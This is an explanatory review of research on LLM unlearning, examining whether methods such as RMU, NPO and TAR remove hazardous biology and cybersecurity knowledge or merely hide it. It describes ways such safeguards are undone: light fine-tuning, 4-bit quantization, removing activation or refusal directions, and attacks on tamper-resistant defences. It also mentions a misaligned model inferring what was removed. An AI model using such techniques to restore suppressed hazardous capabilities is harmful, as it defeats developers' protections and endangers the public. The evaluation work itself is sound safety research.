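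For ordinary questions, a simple bound helps show whether a correct answer could be a lucky guess. If a model that was never taught the answer would get any one version of a question right with probability at most $q$, its chance of getting at least one of $N$ versions right is at most $Nq$. For a detail it would guess one time in a million, that chance is less than 0.5% even with 4,220 versions, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the unlearned model still has the knowledge. For a four-way choice, the bound reaches 100% at four versions and is useless. It also fails if the questions contain hints, because $q$ is then no longer small. By this test, the sentence that Gupta and colleagues' NPO model reproduced word for word is strong evidence of remaining knowledge, but the Kuwait City answer is not.

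To interpret a success rate, testers therefore need to run the same test on a model that was never taught the material. This is easy for invented facts. For biology, it would mean training a large model without the subject, so testers have to rely more on answers too specific to guess.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If 1,000 independent questions of one kind all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that such questions succeed less than about 0.3% of the time. This bound doesn't cover other kinds of question, which an attacker is free to invent. Łucki et al., in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that jailbreaks previously reported as ineffective against unlearning could succeed when applied carefully. A model can also score poorly for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in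 Unlearning Methods* (2025) traced the low WMDP scores of some unlearned models to the format of their answers.

Asking more questions can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Fine-tuning the model is a harsher test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites evidence that the success rate of fine-tuning attacks tends to be an upper limit on what prompts can achieve.

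## Tests that retrain an unlearned model

Someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it a little and see whether the missing knowledge comes back, without having to find the right question. The obvious way is to fine-tune it on the forget set, and Łucki et al. point out that the original work on RMU had already recovered hazardous knowledge this way. But models learn from the text they train on, so the fine-tuning might have taught the answers afresh instead of recovering them from the weights. Counting training steps can't distinguish these cases unless someone knows how many steps a model with no trace of the knowledge would have needed.

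### Splitting the facts in two

To get around this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, randomly split unrelated facts that a model knows into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They make the model unlearn both sets, fine-tune it on $T$ alone, and measure its accuracy on $V$. Suppose $T$ includes the year Pac-Man came out, 1980, and $V$ includes the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, 1975. Learning the first date doesn't reveal the second, so if the model can pick out 1975 again after this fine-tuning, the year was still in its weights.

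Fine-tuning on $T$ can help the model answer questions on $V$ because the unlearning probably hid both in the same way, so undoing this for $T$ may also undo it for $V$.

Deeb and Roger also give a definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

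$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In a world where the organisation dated from 1949, the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. High accuracy on $V$ shows that a method falls short of this. Low accuracy proves less, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and then bringing back $T$ would do nothing for $V$. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent halves.

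The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. One set covered the years of twentieth-century events. Another came from MMLU, with its subjects sorted into groups that had little in common. The third came from WMDP. Deeb and Roger discarded questions that resembled each other or tested skills, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cyber questions. In each run, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of these and tested it on the other 157. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the fine-tuning and testing.

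They tried gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and set the strength of each so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. On all three sets, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. Even when they strengthened RMU until retained accuracy dropped to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered most of the forgotten years. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the methods failed to remove these facts.

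Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model that was certain to still contain the knowledge it had been trained to unlearn. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

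### How much is 88%?

The 88% is a ratio, which Deeb and Roger call the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning on } T}.$$

Giving the original model the same fine-tuning is sensible, since practice with the question format could raise any model's score. But the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score divided by the original's, doesn't account for guessing. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the original model scores 65% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 57%. The recovery rate is 57/65, or about 88%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the unlearned model is 32 points above chance and the original is 40 points above it, which makes the recovery rate 80% when measured from chance. A model that had lost all of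 these facts would still have a recovery rate of about 38% from guessing.

The number of questions also affects how precise the result is. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in each accuracy at no more than about 5.5 points. In the example, this means that anywhere from 66% to 94% of the margin above chance could have come back, and even 66% would be far from removal.

### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

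A fourth set of facts gave a different result, but only after a correction. These were random birth years for invented people, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before they could make it forget them. In the first version of the paper, these facts came back like all the others. Then a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and a few people were found to appear more than once with different birthdays.

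Once Deeb and Roger had fixed the data, gradient difference and training on wrong answers both had recovery rates below 35%. No model can score more than 100%, so accuracy on the held-out birthdays must have been below 35% too. A copy of the model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning. The difference is within the margin of error, so these two methods may have removed the birthdays. RMU's recovery rate stayed high because it had not removed them.

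This makes the other results more convincing, because a method can evidently do well on the test. It also casts doubt on TOFU, where the model learns about invented authors, also through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that benchmarks of this kind may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

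A random birthday may also be easy to remove cleanly because it is connected to nothing else the model knows. Roger doubts this explanation, because the exact year of an event is nearly as isolated, and retraining recovered the years about as fully as the WMDP facts. With only one fine-tuned dataset, neither explanation is well established. Still, a good TOFU score should count as only weak evidence that a method can remove virology a model learned in pretraining, though a bad score is still informative.

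### Ten examples, or a single step

Hazardous knowledge can return after very little fine-tuning, even on harmless text. Łucki et al. (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) took the RMU model released by Li and colleagues and fine-tuned it on ten examples from the biology retain set. Its WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, far more than ten texts could have taught it. Łucki et al. call the examples unrelated, which is a little overstated because they cover general biology, but the retain set is designed to exclude the forget set's material.

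They repeated the test on a model unlearned with NPO and on one trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions. Retraining on ten examples raised the NPO model's score from 29.5% to 52.7% and the refusal-trained model's from 27.9% to 57.0%. RMU was thus easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. Retraining on a thousand examples fully restored all three models.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested many more methods. They made 64 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B by taking eight snapshots during training with each of eight methods, and added one model that other researchers had released. They tried five attacks through the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations. The table gives WMDP biology scores for some of the methods, with a conversation score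 out of 10 in the last column. ELM and representation rerouting, like RMU, target a whole subject. TAR tries to make a model resist fine-tuning.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
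| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting scored best overall at forgetting the target while keeping other abilities. Prompt attacks gained only two points against it, so it would have looked nearly perfect to someone testing it through a chat window, but tampering brought back 40 points. Only TAR resisted tampering, and its models could barely write a fluent sentence.

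None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. A single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these attacks used biology papers from the forget set, so the model could have learned something from them, but one step is very little training for learning a subject.

These results also matter to companies that never release their weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tested a private prompt attack from UK AISI, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The five exceptions show that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee an upper limit on what prompts might extract.

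### The methods that forgot most

Results for newer unlearning methods are not much different. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) compared 12 methods on four models and ran the same retraining test on 11 of them, fine-tuning each model on 50 documents from the forget set. Some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B follow. General knowledge is measured on most of MMLU, and Adaptive-RMU is a later version of RMU.

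| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | | 65.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Excluding the models that had collapsed, the methods that had seemed to remove the most knowledge also regained the most. Adaptive-RMU regained 42 points and DPO about 6, partly because a model that has lost 43 points has more to regain than one that has lost 6. The third column is more informative because it shows that five methods, which had left the model with scores from 27% to 64%, all ended within about a point of the original. Their scores before retraining were therefore almost no guide to how much knowledge the model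 would have after a short retraining.

Retraining also restored harmless knowledge. Adaptive-RMU had cut accuracy on a small set of ordinary computer security questions from 75% to 30%, and retraining brought it back to 75%. The method seems to have suppressed knowledge related to the forget set as well as the forget set itself.

A low recovery figure can mislead, however. Retraining recovered nothing after gradient ascent here because gradient ascent had wrecked the model, as the model's general score shows. On Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, retraining also recovered almost nothing after most methods, but there the unlearning had hardly lowered the WMDP score. Even a wrecked model may still have the knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent had pushed both general knowledge and WMDP scores down to about chance, yet retraining recovered an average of 16.5 points on WMDP's biology and cyber questions.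 The gradient-difference model in Che and colleagues' study could hardly hold a conversation, but tampering restored nearly all its biology knowledge.

Ataee and Triantafillou wanted to know whether changes inside a model could predict its response to retraining. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculated

$$\hat F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

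where $C$ is a collection of texts and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's prediction error on text $x$. The result is large if a small change to the weight would have a large effect on the error. They then measured how far unlearning had shifted these values. With RMU, the shift was 7.05% on hazardous texts, 6.04% on harmless texts in the same fields and 0.24% on general text. Across the 11 models, a larger shift on hazardous texts tended to go with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). A large internal change is therefore no sign that the knowledge has gone.

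The 50 documents used in this test came from the forget set, so they may have retaught the model some of the answers. Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem. This test also lacked a comparison model that had never been taught the material, which would have shown how much was retaught.

### Forgotten faces

The same problem is worse in a study of vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that recognised ten celebrities and used various methods to make it forget three of them. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of those three people, labelled with the original model's answers.

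Most methods failed. Retraining on 1% of the photographs, roughly a dozen, undid over 80% of the forgetting in a method called SLUG. Mmunlearner, which changes only selected weights, lasted longest. It began to fail seriously only after retraining on half of the photographs, or three quarters if the test question was worded differently.

But the photographs were labelled with the names, so even a model that had truly forgotten the three faces could learn them again, and a dozen pictures might be enough to start. Retraining on two of the people and testing on the third would have been closer to Deeb and Roger's design. The ranking of methods is still useful because the retraining was the same for all of them, but the absolute amount of recovery is little evidence of how much knowledge had survived.

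Lin and colleagues also retrained the models on up to 1,000 pictures unrelated to the celebrities. The models did not recover the forgotten names, and they got worse at recognising the people they were supposed to remember. Retraining on arbitrary data therefore does not always reverse unlearning. Łucki et al. got a different result with ten biology texts, perhaps because those texts were much closer to the forgotten subject.

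### Undoing it by accident

Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and only 3.5 at 4 bits. People therefore often round the weights before running a model on cheaper hardware, a step known as quantization. In its simplest form, each weight $w$ in a block becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

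where $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200 (real weights are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same). The gap between rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits, which erases the change. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so they stay different. At 4 bits, a move from 36 to 39 would change the rounded value from 25 to 50, but if the weights are evenly spread, a shift of 3 changes the rounded value of only 12% of them. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so after coarse rounding, the unlearned model may be mostly the same as the original.

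Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods that protect other abilities kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

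| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retained text | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Gradient ascent on its own withstood rounding only because it had destroyed the model's other abilities. In the second row, rounding did not help a model that had never trained on the novels, so rounding cannot be the source of the text that reappeared in the other models. Those models had learned the novels by fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's models had learned the birthdays, so methods can fail to remove fine-tuned material too.

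One remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of extra ones, which allowed larger updates with less damage. They merged the extra weights into the model before rounding it, and in some combinations recall of the novels stayed near zero at 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also produced models that reproduced little of the forgotten text at 4 bits, but on the news articles their score on questions about the content rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8.

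Other results suggest that making unlearning withstand rounding can greatly reduce accuracy on what the model should keep. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, trained extra weights in a similar way but rounded them without merging. Gradient difference had cut accuracy on forgotten TOFU questions to 0.8%, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 15.1%. Merged models did not show this effect. Their method designed to withstand rounding did so, but accuracy on the remaining authors was only 4.5%, compared with about 52% for plain gradient ascent. These figures need some caution, because the simulated 8-bit rounding gave a score of zero even for models that had not forgotten anything, which suggests a fault in the simulation.

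Surviving rounding shows only that a method's changes to the weights are too big to be rounded away. Someone with the weights can still fine-tune the model to try to recover the removed knowledge.

### Surviving knowledge, or a gap that refills?

Soon after the 2024 study, readers raised an objection with Roger that applies to all the retraining tests. Suppose someone removed all of a model's knowledge of Harry Potter and nothing else. The model would still know about boarding schools, wizards and English children's books, and this related knowledge might let it relearn Harry Potter from a little fine-tuning, even though none of the original knowledge had survived.

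Roger replied, mainly on practical grounds, that if light fine-tuning can use the gap left by unlearning to recover the knowledge, there is little reason to trust that a criminal could not do the same, or that a misaligned model would not detect the gap and infer what was missing. Roger imagined a method that replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. The true facts would be gone in a sense, but anyone who spotted the pattern could reverse it.

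This seems right for security, and there is also a more direct answer when the facts are independent. A hole that leads the model to 1975 rather than 1978 must contain the year in some form, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the information is still there. The objection is much stronger against tests that retrain on the forgotten material itself, such as those by Lin and colleagues and by Ataee and Triantafillou. It also has some force for a connected subject like virology, where a model might infer one fact from others.

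Some methods, such as rounding, recover knowledge without retraining, so the model can't have relearned it. Łucki et al. found another by comparing the activations of the original and RMU models on hazardous questions. They identified one direction in each layer that separated the two models, and removed it while the unlearned model was running. Its WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. They made the same change for every question, so it could hardly have supplied the individual answers. With the same method, the NPO model reached only 45.1%, so more of its knowledge may have been removed.

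For retraining tests, the way to decide is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts. If $A$ is accuracy after that fine-tuning, the share of the knowledge that survived is roughly

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never taught}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never taught}}}.$$

In the earlier example, the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one 57%. If the never-taught model reaches 30%, $S$ is 27/35, or 77%, and most of the knowledge was still in the unlearned model. If it reaches 55%, $S$ is only 20%, and most of the apparent recovery was new learning or inference.

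Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays but not for the facts from pretraining. Lee and colleagues used the same idea in their experiment with Korean, where the models were small enough to train twice. For dangerous biology in a large model, the control has to be a model whose developers filtered the subject out before training, and it should otherwise be as similar as possible to the unlearned model. If the control had also seen less of ordinary biology, it would learn more slowly for that reason alone, and $S$ would be too high.

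## Studies of what unlearning changes inside the network

Retraining can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but not how unlearning kept it out of the model's answers. To find out, researchers compare what happens inside a model before and after unlearning.

Most of them look at the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model carries from its first layer to its last for every token. Each layer adds something to the list, and the final version determines the probabilities of the next token. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the stream with a certain strength, then adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that strength. If $x_\ell$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the attention part adds, and $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the strength and the fixed vector of neuron $i$, then

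$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove the hacking fact could therefore affect the biblical one.

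### Scoring without the letters

A low WMDP score may only mean that unlearning has disrupted the model's choice of letter. Shone and Dunlap checked for this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on 23 November 2026 as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They tested open models that had gone through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material, removing the answer letters and comparing the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers.

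Some of the models had scored close to 25% with the letters. But 14 of the 23 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, according to a Chinese press report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Guessing would pick the correct answer on a quarter of them. A model that knew nothing about cybersecurity might do somewhat better, because the correct answer sometimes sounds the most natural, but wording alone seems unlikely to account for over half.

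Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They describe two ways this happens, both unintended side effects of training a model to do badly on certain text.

### Noise that the topic sets off

In some unlearned models, cybersecurity text acts like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden response built in by training. Text on this topic disrupts the model's internal computation, but the model works normally on other topics. The methods that looked most successful under the usual scoring produced models like this.

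In two of the models, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions all pushed the residual stream in roughly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled only that push, the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first rose from between a third and a half to roughly three quarters or more. This suggests that 14 out of 23 is an undercount. If these percentages refer to the same questions as the main test, neither model reached "most", so neither is among the 14, although both still had much of the knowledge.

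Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already found something similar in RMU. RMU trains a model to turn hazardous text into a fixed random vector, so one would expect noise, but they wanted to know whether any knowledge remained in the model. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. On hazardous prompts, the two models' streams suddenly diverged at layer 8, where the RMU model's stream also became much larger. The RMU model's replies consisted of line breaks and stray words.

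They then estimated the direction of the noise from the average difference between the two models and stopped the RMU model from adding anything in that direction. The model wrote coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of its lost biology score and 45% of its lost cybersecurity score. Based on the scores Li and colleagues published, that would raise biology from 31% to about 54%, compared with 64% before unlearning. In one example, however, the repaired model fluently denied something the original had stated, so coherent writing did not prove that it had recovered the knowledge.

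Arditi and Chughtai thought the part of the score they didn't recover reflected a deeper kind of unlearning. RMU's training changes the vectors that neurons add but not the patterns they respond to. A neuron that used to contribute something useful to a virology answer may now contribute noise, and removing the noise doesn't restore the useful part. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. Łucki et al. recovered the whole biology score from the same model by removing a separate direction at each layer. So for biology, at least, the "deeper" part was probably more noise that removing a single direction had missed.

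This explains why fine-tuning on ten general biology texts was enough to bring back about 400 answers. The same noise covered every answer, so the fine-tuning only had to stop the model from adding it and didn't have to teach the model any virology. This would also explain why Deeb and Roger could fine-tune a model on some facts and recover unrelated ones.

### Answers blocked near the output

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR seem instead to let the correct answer form partway through the layers, then suppress it shortly before the output. 新智元 reports that these methods amplified a group of neurons that were already active on every kind of text. Most fired 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, and the increase reached hundreds of times with TAR.

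Each of the models has about 460,000 neurons. When the researchers returned only a few dozen neurons to their earlier state in several of the models, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Making a model get a single fact wrong usually required switching off more of the neurons behind it, between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts in the companion study. The two experiments measured different things, but they suggest why fine-tuning hides knowledge. Training changes whatever lowers the loss fastest, and turning up a few neurons near the output may be much easier than finding and undoing everything that contributes to thousands of separate facts.

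If the neurons that block an answer are active on all text, turning them up will affect all text, which may also explain some of the damage to other abilities. TAR turned them up the most, and in Che and colleagues' tests its models could barely write a fluent sentence.

An earlier experiment points to the same part of the network. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, started from the two terms in a neuron's contribution. Unlearning could change the vectors $v_i$, where the facts are thought to be, or it could leave them alone and change the strengths $m_i$, so that the model no longer uses them. They applied DPO and gradient difference to Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, taking ten well-known subjects for each. Then they put one ingredient of the original model back at a time, in five neighbouring layers, and calculated

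$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $E$ is the average squared difference from the original model's next-token scores. A recovery of 1 means that the predictions match the original's again.

Hong and colleagues found that restoring the original vectors produced almost no recovery, with scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the original strengths in the last two or three layers raised recovery to 0.8 or more. Restoring both the strengths and the attention part raised it above 0.9, even with the unlearned model's vectors still in place, so unlearning must have left those vectors nearly intact.

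The 0.8 is less impressive than it looks because the restored strengths came from running the original model on the same questions. By the last few layers, that model had already computed the answer, so the restored strengths may have carried some of it into the unlearned model. The experiment is good evidence of where unlearning changed the network, but weaker evidence that the unlearned model could have reached the answer without help.

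*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem because it transfers nothing between models. It compared the stream before and after unlearning for identical inputs in five languages. The two versions were nearly the same through the first two thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger gap for Chinese, and diverged sharply only in the last third.

### Is the model just refusing?

Ronchetti's Qwen model kept its knowledge but refused to answer, so other unlearned models might also only be refusing. In chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, and removing that direction stops the model from refusing. If an unlearned model still has the biology knowledge and is only refusing, removing the direction should restore its WMDP score.

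One researcher tried this on six public versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained to unlearn WMDP's biology material with a different method. In the version that used ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero. The biology score did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, so refusal was not what was hiding the answers in that model.

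The other five models gave no clear result. Some produced text too garbled to count as either refusing or complying, and one complied with most harmful requests even before unlearning. The original Llama, by contrast, had refused 98% of harmful requests, so unlearning had weakened a separate safeguard in that model. Neither WMDP nor MMLU would reveal this.

Removing the direction that separated each unlearned model from the original worked much better, as it had for Arditi and Chughtai. It recovered 57% of the lost score for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU and 19% for a method called IDK-AP. It also recovered 64% for NPO, but that model wrote gibberish whatever the prompt, so its higher score may not mean much. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology, raised the RMU model's score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%.

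The researcher also read a sample of the explanations the two RMU models gave when removing the direction had changed their answer to the correct one. Only 40% to 47% of these explanations supported the answer. The rest contradicted it, made no sense or were irrelevant. On questions the models had got right all along, 60% to 63% of the explanations supported the answer, so the unlearned models often gave poor explanations even without a changed answer. Still, a recovered multiple-choice score probably overstates how much knowledge an attacker could use, and this applies to most of the retraining results as well.

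### What the readings can miss

All of these experiments depend on some way of reading the stream. The simplest is the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, where the final stream is turned into word probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer. If unlearning has rotated the stream, the lens finds nothing, so knowledge can appear to be gone when later layers might still be able to use it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) instead uses the Jacobian lens, which first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the stream.

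Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, let the original model do the reading. They ran the unlearned model on a question about one of TOFU's invented authors, copied its stream at one layer into the original model, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. If the copied stream still carries the fact, the probability should hardly change. They did the same with a model that had never learned the fact, which shows how large the fall should be if the fact is missing. With $\Delta_\ell$ for the fall in log-probability at layer $\ell$, the score is

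$$\frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{never taught}}\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{never taught}}}, \qquad r_\ell = \frac{\Delta_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_\ell^{\text{never taught}}},$$

where $r_\ell$ is kept between 0 and 1, and layers in which the never-taught model makes almost no difference don't count. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact and 1 that it is as absent as in the never-taught model.

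In one model trained to say that it didn't know, nearly all of the information about an author's genre was still usable in the middle layers. This test gave an erasure score of only 0.21, while the logit lens gave 0.80, which would suggest near-complete erasure.

*TULIP* (2026) objects that the receiving model in experiments of this type already knows the fact and may fill it in by itself, so a right answer doesn't prove that the copied stream contained it. The comparison with a never-taught model answers much of this objection, because the receiving model would have the same chance to fill in the fact when the stream came from the never-taught model.

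Lee, Kim and Jo scored 150 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, made with eight methods, on how deeply the facts had been removed. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the facts from models that hadn't. Among the versions that did best on standard measures, one per method, only UNDIAL (0.87) and AltPO (0.82) passed it. SimNPO scored 0.74, RMU 0.67, NPO 0.62 and gradient difference 0.52. Some methods may therefore remove a good deal of the knowledge, but a method that passes this test can still fail others. In Gupta and colleagues' attacks, a larger model unlearned with AltPO still correctly credited an invented author with a Prix Goncourt. UNDIAL did very badly on tests of whether an attacker could tell that the model had trained on the forgotten data.

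To study knowledge from pretraining, Wei and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer to write out what the residual stream contained. They found that unlearning methods mostly left the content in place on both WMDP and TOFU, and that a model could fail every multiple-choice question while a decoder could still read the answers. However, a decoder could learn some of the answers from its own training, a problem that retraining tests share.

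The models in these experiments are small, mostly with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and nobody knows whether knowledge stays hidden in the same two ways in much larger ones. Nearly all the tests cover short facts with known answers, so they can't show whether a model can still plan an attack, which may require combining many facts.

Measurements that suggest knowledge was removed are harder to interpret than measurements that find it still there. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training changes at layer 30 left the targeted facts about as readable as before, while changes at layers 9 and 16 cut recall to almost nothing (1.5% in English). The facts may have been removed, but the measurement used the logit lens, so they may instead have been rotated into a form the lens can't read. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) trained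 simple classifiers to pick out the right WMDP biology answer from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. They succeeded about 68% of the time after older unlearning methods and 31.5% after the paper's own method, which is not far above chance. Such classifiers detect only knowledge that is represented simply, and the model's later layers may still be able to use knowledge the classifiers miss.

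## Newer methods that report deeper removal

The methods in the earlier retraining tests mostly hide knowledge, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. Several research groups have since designed methods to withstand that fine-tuning. The best of them keep a model's score on some WMDP questions close to chance, even after an attack that fully restores a model unlearned with gradient ascent. These results are the best evidence that unlearning after training can work, although most come from the methods' own developers.

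### Practising against attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, from 2024, introduced TAR, which rehearses the attack during training. The program repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a$ for an attack from a practice set $\mathcal{A}$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the harmfulness of the attacked model, TAR minimises

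$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathcal{L}(a(\theta))\right]$$

together with a retain loss.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports tests with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The paper's method, TAR, withstood a wide range of these attacks, while most of them defeated older safeguards. But TAR was less reliable when the attacker trained only a small set of weights or used a learning rate (the size of each update) outside the range used in its training, and a real attacker can do either.

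TAR withstood Che and colleagues' tampering too, but it made the model less fluent. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past a version of TAR that protects refusals. They didn't need any fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge was still in the model.

RepNoise, another method from 2024, scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning has less to build on. It doesn't rehearse attacks. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports in an appendix that the defence failed when the attacker used 10,000 examples and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The result also depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. At a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the defence lasted for three passes over the data with one seed but failed after one pass with another.

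*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found the same problem. After 20 passes of harmful fine-tuning, RepNoise models had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds (lower is better). Testing only the first seed would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. The paper proposes a competing method, but RepNoise's own appendix supports the criticism. Lee and colleagues also found that RepNoise's protection weakened considerably under longer retraining.

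### Leaving shared knowledge alone

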